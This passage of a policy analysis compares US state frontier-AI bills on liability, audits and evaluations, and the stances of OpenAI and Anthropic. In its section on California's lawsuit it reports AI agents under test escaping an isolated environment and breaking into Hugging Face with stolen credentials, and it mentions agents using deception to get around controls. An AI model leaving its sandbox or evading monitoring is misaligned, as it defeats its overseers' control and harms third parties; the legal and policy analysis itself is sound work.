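Senator Rachel Ventura introduced such a bill in Illinois on February 5, the day after Cunningham filed SB 3444. She told Transformer that the fear of being sued might encourage companies to do "a little bit more research" before releasing a product. Transformer describes her bill, SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), as deliberately expansive and calls SB 3444 "practically the inverse" of it.

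The bill would make a developer liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, which is close to the existing law of negligence. The largest change is that the bill would define generative AI systems as products, settling the question of whether AI is one. It also defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by saying that it never meant its model to be good at chemistry. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative, such as a different way of training or releasing the model, would have reduced the danger without making the product much less useful.

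SB 3502 also rewards disclosure, and more sensibly than SB 3444 did. If a company had tested its system following industry best practices, reduced the foreseeable risks and disclosed them, a court would presume that the product was not defective. The families in the gas attack could still take the company to trial and try to prove otherwise.

However, the bill is poorly drafted. It lists failures in the product's design, its warnings and the company's express promises about it, joined by "and" where "or" was almost certainly intended. Read literally, the bill would require a plaintiff to prove all three. The people who died on the station platform had never relied on any promise from the developer, so their families could not win under the bill. The families would keep their ordinary claims, because the bill adds to existing law rather than replacing it.

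SB 315, which both companies later supported, includes none of this. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives victims no right to sue.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. They left that environment, which KQED notes they had not been told to do, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests.

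The damage was small. Hugging Face said publicly that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. But the agents acted without human direction and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, which is the second kind of conduct in SB 3444's definition of critical harm. The same attack on a more important target could have caused a catastrophe.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under existing law. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a whole community, such as fumes from a factory. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* discusses whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster. Bonta is attempting something similar, since he wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models.

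The suit avoids several problems that the gas attack families would face. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no criminal user stands between the company and the harm. The state also does not have to show that a model is a product or prove what each victim lost. It still has to address foreseeability, and it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

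OpenAI responds that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. It adds that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published both its own technical report and an independent one. Its objection to being singled out deserves consideration as a complaint about fairness, but it is a weak defense on foreseeability, because a careful company plans for a danger that its whole industry has identified.

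The nuisance claim is riskier. California's courts have applied the doctrine more broadly than most, and have held paint companies responsible for the cost of removing lead paint from homes. But Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta also has to persuade a judge that the risk of another escape is a nuisance now, before it has hurt anyone.

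In its complaint, the state seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $400,000, a small amount for OpenAI. The state could ask for far more by counting every misleading statement to every customer as a separate violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order on testing could cost the company more than the penalties.

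The case also bears on Lior's worry about proof. Bonta's allegations, if he can support them, come close to describing recklessness, so a shield like SB 3444's might not have protected OpenAI. But even with subpoena power, Bonta says he received "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A court can order a company to hand over more once a suit begins, but a family that had to prove what OpenAI's managers knew would start with much less than the state did.

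### What would settle the dispute

Rulings in the Florida State cases would best show how far existing law makes developers liable. If appeals courts hold that a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility, the right Anthropic defended has little value in the gas attack, and legislators who want deterrence will have to create a new claim, as Dempsey once proposed. If the cases reach juries, a shield would take away a substantial right. A ruling that a model's answers are protected speech would matter more than either outcome, because the states could not reverse it. California's case will clarify less about compensation, but it could establish that a developer's loss of control over its own agents is a foreseeable result of poor testing.

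Insurers could help test the argument that the risk is uninsurable by stating how many billions of dollars of catastrophe cover they would sell to a frontier developer, at what price, and whether better safety practices would lower that price. If a developer could buy $20 billion of cover for a small share of its revenue, the argument would fail for any disaster causing less than $20 billion in damage. If insurers refused to sell cover at any reasonable price, even after inspecting the developer's tests, a cap on damages would become much easier to defend. So would a shared fund or a government guarantee, because victims would still need someone to pay them.

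## SB 315, the audit law both companies supported

In mid-May OpenAI disavowed the liability shield in SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who had testified for the bill in April, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". According to Transformer, which obtained her testimony, she wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward matching state and national standards. She said the company had been "silent on the provision" about liability and that some people had taken this as an endorsement. OpenAI also joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which requires an annual audit and has no liability shield.

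### Was OpenAI neutral on the shield?

Niedermeyer described OpenAI's April statements accurately. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), company spokesperson Jamie Radice had said that approaches like SB 3444 "focus on what matters most" and had not mentioned liability. Niedermeyer's own April testimony had been about inconsistent state rules, so OpenAI was already giving that reason before May. She had also told the senators that Illinois, California and New York could "really lead in advancing aligned frameworks", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

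But it is hard to see how anyone could support SB 3444 without having a view on its shield. The bill's safety documents and its federal and European agreements were only ways to qualify for the shield, so without it the bill would have given developers no reason to produce the documents or enter the agreements.

OpenAI also had a month to correct the impression. Wired's first report, on April 9, was about the shield, and Radice responded by supporting the bill's approach. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Cunningham, the sponsor, gave up on sweeping liability relief on April 14, but OpenAI didn't reject it until May. The company had asked the federal government for liability protections a year earlier. It probably wanted the shield, or was at least happy to accept it, and dropped it once it became unpopular.

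Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, suggests the change may have come because OpenAI had begun to appreciate the stakes, or because Chris Lehane was "simply reading the room". The political climate had changed. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried members of both parties in Congress, and the White House was reportedly considering some form of vetting for frontier models before release.

OpenAI gave up very little by disavowing the shield, which was already dead. Endorsing SB 315 was a bigger commitment, since the company would have to pay for an audit every year and publish the results. Hashim thought this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. OpenAI also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to develop auditing standards. If OpenAI had only wanted to end some bad publicity, it could have stopped at the disavowal.

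### From a dormant bill to a signed law

SB 315 was an existing bill whose text legislators replaced. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 and that it lay dormant from that April until May 2026. Illinois legislators often reuse dormant bills this way because they have already passed through the early stages. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Libertyville, filed her first amendment on May 11.

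Transformer describes SB 315 as a continuation of SB 3261, the bill Anthropic supported in April. Another forerunner was SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which Edly-Allen introduced on February 3. It had the same title as SB 315, and both bills directed incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. Unlike SB 315, SB 3312 would also have set up a consortium to develop ILCompute, a public computing service.

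Cunningham announced SB 315 on May 13 as part of an eight-bill package. He said the package was partly a response to a lack of federal action, according to *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026). At a committee hearing the same day, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the bill barely defined who could be an auditor. "I don't see anything that would prohibit my next-door neighbor", he said (Schweikert, 2026).

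Edly-Allen answered him with amendments the following week. They set qualifications for auditors, specified what an audit report must contain and let developers protect confidential material. They also delayed some of the bill's duties to 2028, required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill created no new civil liability. The emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had asked for changes, but it is unclear who asked for which. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 52 votes to 5, with only Republicans against. It sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee the next day.

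Most of the organized opposition came from technology industry groups. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights lists NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association among the bill's opponents. They thought it was premature to require audits when there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. Ninia Linero of TechNet raised a similar concern in committee on May 20, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

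The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also opposed the bill. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. But the bill requires audits only for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so his objection does not apply.

This opposition had little effect in the House, where the Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on May 26 and the full House passed it 110 to 0 the next day. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, then filed a motion to reconsider the vote, but withdrew it on May 29. By then the co-sponsors included Cunningham, who had sponsored the liability shield; Rachel Ventura, whose SB 3502 would have extended liability; and Curran.

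Build American AI announced its support only after the bill passed. It is the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also funds, so two groups with the same backer ended up on different sides. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that one OpenAI researcher saw the late endorsement as "a possible sign of improvement". Endorsing the bill after a unanimous vote carried little political risk, though it makes it harder for the group to attack the law later.

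Pritzker signed the bill in Chicago on July 6, with Anthropic's representatives present. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

### Who is covered and what they must do

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers and puts most of its duties on large ones. It uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53.

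Kudon's better objection is that some small companies might count as frontier developers. The Act counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose) toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's very large open model might therefore become a frontier developer, even if its own share of the work was tiny. Its duties would be light, though. It would have to publish a short report with each model, covering such things as the release date, languages and intended uses. It would also have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect its employees' right to report dangers. The Act's main penalties apply only to large developers.

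As in California, large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In Illinois, the framework must cover ten topics. A company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

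Developers must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

SB 315's reporting deadline is short, but its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If hackers stole a model that can guide a beginner to a working nerve agent, the theft would not qualify until it resulted in death or bodily injury. SB 3261 had a longer deadline of 15 days, but it would have required a report of the theft itself. A report after 15 days is more useful than none, particularly if the thieves need months to make the weapon.

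SB 315 also limits when a developer must report losing control of its model. In July, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. SB 315 would require OpenAI to report an attack like that only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 3261 would have covered any loss of control that showed such a risk, with or without deception.

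Employees who work on these risks can report dangers and violations to the state, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The company must give monthly updates to the person who complained and share complaints with its directors every quarter. The Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

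### Penalties and existing claims

Only the attorney general can seek the Act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include breaking the developer's own framework, failing to hire an auditor, missing an incident report and making a materially misleading statement. The emergency management agency can separately impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file an accurate disclosure statement.

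The Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The families in the railway station gas attack could still sue for negligence. If the developer had skipped a chemical-weapons test it had promised, the state could also seek a penalty, but none of it would go to the families.

A developer can substitute a federal standard for parts of the Act if the agency has approved that standard. Unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires the federal standard to include third-party audits at least as strict as its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer must then meet the federal standard, or it violates the Illinois Act. Under SB 3444, by contrast, signing a federal testing agreement could have been enough.

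### Which duties start in 2027

Published accounts disagree about when the law takes effect. WTTW News reports that the whole Act takes effect on January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the disclosure statement requirement starts in 2027 and the framework and audit requirements start in 2028, but gives no dates for the other duties. Davis Wright Tremaine says the whistleblower rules also start in 2027, but its fuller summary can be read to mean that transparency and incident reports aren't required until 2028.

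SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, under Section 99, and each duty begins then unless its own section gives a later date. Only the framework and audit requirements start later, on January 1, 2028. A company that first becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The 72-hour incident reports, the transparency reports, the ban on misleading statements, the summaries of internal risks, the whistleblower protections and the disclosure statement therefore all start in 2027. A large developer's transparency report must summarize assessments made under its framework, although Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. Until then, the companies can use the frameworks they already publish under California's law.

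The first audit report may not be public until 2029. The Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor "annually" from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could hire one in autumn 2028, receive the report the following spring and publish it a month later.

### What was lost from SB 3261

SB 315 is far stricter than SB 3444 but weaker in several ways than the bill Anthropic backed in April.

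| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claims | Barred for critical harms if the developer qualifies | Not mentioned | Expressly preserved |
| Safety framework | Optional, but needed for the shield | Compulsory, and good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out | Compulsory, but the company sets its own standard |
| Ban on using or releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
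| Annual audit | No | Yes, with no duty to publish | Yes, with a redacted report published |
| Attorney general's access to the audit report | No audit | Unredacted, on request | Redacted |
| Deadline for most incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report of a stolen model before anyone is hurt | No | Yes | No |
| Child safety duties for chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Power to update definitions | No | Attorney general can change them | Agency can only recommend changes |
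| Maximum penalty for a large developer | None set | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Accepted substitutes | European rules, a federal testing agreement or a similar state framework | Equivalent federal or state rules | Equivalent federal rules that include audits |

The most important provisions of SB 3261 missing from SB 315 are the minimum standard for frameworks and the ban on dangerous models. Under SB 315, a company has probably complied if it publishes a framework covering all ten topics, follows it and tells the truth about it, even if the framework is weak.

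Legislators had a reasonable argument for leaving both out, since courts would have had little guidance on what risk was unreasonable. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that SB 315 reflected what lawmakers believed was "politically achievable". The child safety duties were easier to separate, because they concerned a different kind of harm and applied to many companies that had never trained a frontier model.

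Both companies accepted terms they had previously resisted. OpenAI endorsed a law with audits and no shield. Anthropic supported SB 315 with a 72-hour deadline, which it had called too short in both California and New York. It also supported the bill without the ban on dangerous releases. Omitting the ban brought the law closer to Anthropic's 2024 position that the state should not judge a framework before any harm occurred.

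### What an auditor checks

The auditor's main job is to decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the company to follow the framework and sets rules on transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. It does not contain the 72-hour reporting rule or the whistleblower protections, so the audit need not cover those directly.

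The report must describe any material deviation, the reasons for it and how the company could improve. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for board oversight and documented procedures for escalating a serious incident, among other things. The finding on authority could be one of the more revealing parts of the report, because a company can appoint an impressive head of safety without giving that person the power to delay a launch.

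Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. However, the company can make them read it on its premises and forbid them from copying documents or taking notes. Some of these limits are sensible, since a leaked test report might help someone build a weapon. But an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the company disputes, or to compare this year's records with last year's.

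Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation or sue to see the redacted material, whereas SB 3261 would have let the office request it.

### What an audit can show

The audit is most useful when a company breaks a specific promise. Suppose that, in the gas attack, the developer's framework said professional chemists would test every new model, and the company skipped the test to meet a launch date. Under California's law, the attorney general might never find out unless an employee came forward. An Illinois auditor would ask for the test records and find none. The families could use the published report in their negligence suit.

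The audit is much less useful if the company promised only the short questionnaire in its framework. The auditor would confirm that the company had run it and issue a clean report. Scott Wisor, whose organization helped shape the law, told WTTW News that a developer could do everything in its framework, with the evaluator's confirmation, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". The developer might show the clean report to a jury as evidence of its care. The families would then have to explain that the auditor had checked whether the company followed its framework, and that the framework required too little.

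Vague promises create a similar problem. NYU Stern cites a framework in which a company says it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find a breach of that sentence, because the company complies whether or not it consults anyone. The audit could make this worse by giving a company's lawyers another reason to replace "will" with "may". SB 315 dropped SB 3261's requirement that the auditor list unclear passages, but a good auditor would still list them, which nothing prohibits.

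A company can also change the commitments in its framework. If a test threatened to delay a launch, the company could remove the test from the framework, release the model and publish the revised framework up to 30 days after the change. The auditor might then find no violation. The company would still have to justify the change publicly, and a justification written shortly after such a launch would attract attention.

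The audit also comes late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, as Transformer noted in May, and at that pace an annual audit would cover eight or nine models. Most would have been in use for months before the audit began. An audit cannot stop a gas attack that has already happened. It can only make the company less willing to skip the test, because an auditor will ask for the records.

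These limits weaken the industry's main objection, raised by TechNet, that audits would require subjective judgments. Checking whether a company ran the tests it said it would run takes less subjective judgment than deciding whether a model is safe, which experts cannot yet agree on how to measure. Auditors would still have to decide which deviations are "material", but financial auditors make that kind of decision all the time. Hashim also took the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the largest companies did not expect compliance to be onerous.

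### Are there enough auditors?

Under SB 315, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

Few organizations clearly meet all of these conditions. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because accounting and compliance firms may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. The firm suggests that companies already doing cybersecurity audits could hire the missing experts before 2028. This seems feasible because only a handful of developers are large enough to need an audit. The harder problem may be that the people who best understand how to test frontier models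 often work for the companies that build them, or have recently left.

A small market also threatens auditors' independence. If an auditor has only three possible clients, losing one over a harsh report would seriously hurt its business. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years.

The ban on financial interests may not cover an auditor that also sells the developer other services. Similar arrangements have caused problems in accounting. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting and other work for Enron than from auditing it. Congress later barred accounting firms from selling many such services to the public companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. SB 315 creates no similar board or license for auditors, although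 a developer that hired an unqualified one could face a penalty.

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards of that kind, but no accepted set exists yet for frontier AI. NYU Stern argues that the law will push people to develop them, and that the emergency management agency could help by issuing nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency would need to issue that guidance during 2027 to influence the first contracts between developers and their auditors.

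## Should each new state law match the last or go further?

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in Illinois, but they disagreed again when Massachusetts took up frontier safety. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to require outside evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days, as well as an annual audit like the one in Illinois. Anthropic supported the proposal, while OpenAI asked legislators to copy Illinois instead.

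Both companies were following their stated policies. OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, and Anthropic wants new laws to add duties as models become more capable. Fernandez told WIRED that the 2025 transparency laws were "a really important start" but that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

| Law or bill | Outside check on large developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
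|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | None required | No formal position on record; "pleased" after the signing | Supported |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | None required | Supported | Supported |
| Illinois SB 3444, never passed | None required | Supported, then rejected the liability shield | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in 2026 | Annual audit | Supported | Supported |
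| Massachusetts Senate proposal, under negotiation | Annual audit, plus an evaluation at least every 120 days | Opposed | Supported |

OpenAI's call for matching laws covers only frontier safety. In July Lehane invited the states to keep experimenting in other areas, including youth protection, electricity and AI education. Rhode Island enacted chatbot safeguards in June, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Such laws don't conflict with OpenAI's plan.

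### How closely the three laws match

New York's law was originally quite different from California's. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the agreed amendments passed the state Senate 58 to 1 in January. Hochul signed them on March 27. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as most of the Illinois law.

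The amended act no longer requires an annual audit, though some accounts say it does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amendments dropped the requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also finds no audit requirement in the final version.

The three laws now share their main thresholds and most of their definitions. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies center, says they look like "an intentionally coordinated set". The approach may spread further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites Michigan's HB 4668 as one of the bills that reflect it.

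MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* slightly overstates the similarity in describing the laws' enforcement as nearly identical and left only to each state's attorney general. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The deadlines and maximum penalties differ too. New York and Illinois are stricter than California, requiring most incident reports within 72 hours and allowing penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

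On both points, Illinois legislators chose the stricter of two models. They were already tightening the common standard before they added the audit.

The laws could also diverge without new legislation. KPMG's comparison shows that a different body administers the law in each state. New York's new office will update definitions as technology and standards change, while California's Department of Technology conducts its own annual review. If New York's regulators broadened the definition of a safety incident and California's legislature didn't, developers would face a new difference between the two laws.

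A state that copies another state's law also copies its mistakes. Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer need not report a stolen model until someone is hurt. This gap comes from California's SB 53, which defines the incident in almost the same words. An Illinois legislator who wanted to close the gap had to depart from California's text.

### What the differences cost

In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring tells developers that the three laws are similar enough for one compliance program to cover safety frameworks, transparency reports, incidents, audits and whistleblowers. It advises them to plan for the strictest deadline and use it everywhere. This is some of the best evidence on the cost of compliance, because law firms sell compliance work and have little reason to play down how hard it is.

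On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework that Crowell & Moring describes as expressly designed to align with all three states' requirements. If one document can align with all three, the differences between them cannot be costing OpenAI much.

Some costs do rise with each new state. Lawyers have to follow several agencies, and KPMG lists a fee that charges large developers their share of a state's costs of administering the law. Developers above the revenue threshold can easily afford this. But the laws will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that the number above the computing threshold will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will probably come from companies that already have a compliance program.

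This evidence only partly supports OpenAI's call for similar state laws. Compliance is cheap largely because the laws are so alike. But it has stayed cheap even though the states chose different deadlines and penalties, so a state can evidently go somewhat further than its neighbors without creating the patchwork OpenAI warns about.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring outside experts to examine a model, since they can change their methods as the technology changes.

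### Was the Illinois audit a step toward matching laws?

On its face, the audit made the laws less alike, as Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained in May. OpenAI's policy, taken literally, should have led the company to the same conclusion.

According to MultiState, the experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 had already recommended third-party audits and called independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". Advocates finally got audits into law in Illinois, with OpenAI's support.

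Two months later, Lehane counted audits among his core elements, in effect raising OpenAI's definition of the shared standard to include what the strictest state had just done. Terms.Law (2026) takes the two companies' support for SB 315 as evidence that wanting state laws to match and wanting them to get stricter can lead to the same position on a bill.

That is right, but it makes OpenAI's policy harder to apply, because a new duty that looks like fragmentation when one state proposes it looks like part of the standard once OpenAI has accepted it.

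### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts senators attached their AI rules to a $575 million economic development package, which they passed just after midnight on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version, passed on July 8, has no rules on frontier AI, so the two chambers have to negotiate.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that set out the new duties, begins by following Illinois's SB 315 closely. A large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance, on terms so similar that one auditor could probably do most of the work for both states.

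The amendment then adds two duties that Illinois lacks. A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its released models and any internal model that is materially more capable. The report would need enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Outside evaluators would have to make their own assessment at least every 120 days. They would get access to the developer's most capable models, judge each type of catastrophic risk, and examine how far the models can automate AI research. They would publish the results themselves and state whether they disagreed with the company's report.

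In the version of the railway station gas attack where the developer had promised only a short questionnaire about chemical weapons, an Illinois auditor would confirm that the company ran the questionnaire and report no violation. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to assess how much the model could help someone make the gas. If the evaluator found that it could help a great deal, both the developer and the public would know. A developer that carried on regardless would struggle to claim in court that it was unaware of the danger.

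The evaluation might still come too late, because the amendment ties it to the calendar and to risk reports rather than to a model's release. If Anthropic kept releasing models at its spring pace, two or three could reach the public between evaluations. Ryan (2026) points out in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state also couldn't use the findings to halt AI development.

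### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators on August 18 and 19, asking them to follow Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). PYMNTS reports that the company warned of "fragmented oversight" across the country. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency creates confusion without improving safety.

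The argument about confusion is the weaker part of the case. The Massachusetts duties would add to the Illinois ones without contradicting them, so a developer could easily obey both laws, though it would have to pay for more work.

How much further a new law goes is a fair concern. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. He is right that the evaluations go much deeper. But people could keep using a model throughout an evaluation, which they can't do with a car whose engine is in pieces.

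The schedules for risk reports and evaluations also don't match. A developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report. Those reports could come 180 days apart, but evaluations could be no more than 120 days apart. Depending on how the attorney general read these rules, a developer might need three or four evaluations a year. Legislators could fix this by putting reports and evaluations on the same timetable.

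OpenAI also argues that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. That would be a serious drawback, but the amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Any delay would be indirect, perhaps because engineers working on the release also had to answer evaluators' questions, or because a company chose to hold a launch until it had a favorable report. OpenAI's objection would be much stronger against a bill that required approval before release.

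OpenAI's best argument concerns who should do independent assessments. It wants the federal government to handle them, and Lehane warned in July against states taking on highly technical reviews. Massachusetts would avoid part of this problem by leaving the evaluations to private experts instead of state employees. But those experts would not have the classified information that a federal agency can use, and there are few of them. If five states each required separate evaluations, the same experts would spend time repeating similar tests for different reports.

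Google raised the related objection that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and compliance would be uncertain. It is right about the results, because two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. Its argument about compliance is weaker, because a developer would comply by hiring qualified evaluators, giving them access and answering their questions, even if their report was unfavorable.

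The amendment would start the evaluations on January 1, 2027, for companies that already qualified as large developers, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators' qualifications. The first evaluations could therefore happen before those standards were published. The standards also would not cover how to evaluate a model.

Other opponents had objected to much weaker requirements. *Comments on MA H 5227 Section 106* (2026), from the technology trade associations CCIA and SIIA, opposed a frontier transparency section in an earlier version of the package. The same groups' *Comments on MA H5562 Amendment 166* (2026) raised practical concerns about a proposed audit requirement. OpenAI's position is more moderate, since it asked Massachusetts to adopt an audit that these groups did not want.

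OpenAI's statements are harder to reconcile. Three weeks after its letters to Massachusetts, Lehane wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts. On the most charitable reading, OpenAI will accept stricter state checks on a company's procedures but wants the federal government to judge the models. That would fit what Lehane said in July, but his endorsement that day of two California bills on outside assessors and auditors makes the distinction less clear.

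### Anthropic's support

Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Encode and the Secure AI Project also support it.

The proposal closely resembles Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published the month before the Senate vote, which also combined regular risk reports with independent public reviews. This doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the amendment, but critics who worry about OpenAI's influence over the shared standard should also consider Anthropic's, because each company would like other states to adopt a design it already favors.

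Anthropic has a better reply on substance than on process. The evaluations address a weakness in SB 315, which lets a company pass its audit by promising little. They would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

Its record in 2026 is also fairly consistent. It supported a stricter bill than SB 315, accepted SB 315 when the legislature would go no further, and then backed a stronger proposal in the next state. But a policy of going further sets no limit. The speed of AI progress would equally justify evaluations every 60 days, or every 30. At some point the public would learn nothing new from the extra reports, and experts would spend time on them that they could use to test something else.

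### What later bills could reveal

The nearest test is in Massachusetts. The chambers appointed negotiators on July 30, but the negotiators had not agreed by December 3, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The bill dies if they don't agree before the session ends on January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left these rules out of her original proposal, would also have to accept them. In its *Letter to Legislative Leaders on EcoDev Bill* (2026), the Massachusetts High Technology Council urged negotiators not to make the state a "regulatory outlier", although that warning covered the whole package.

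If the negotiators kept the annual audit and dropped the evaluations, OpenAI would get what it asked for. Anthropic would probably accept that law, as it accepted SB 315. A law that kept the evaluations would be more revealing, because OpenAI would have to either add them to its list of core elements, as it did with the Illinois audit, or ask other states not to adopt them.

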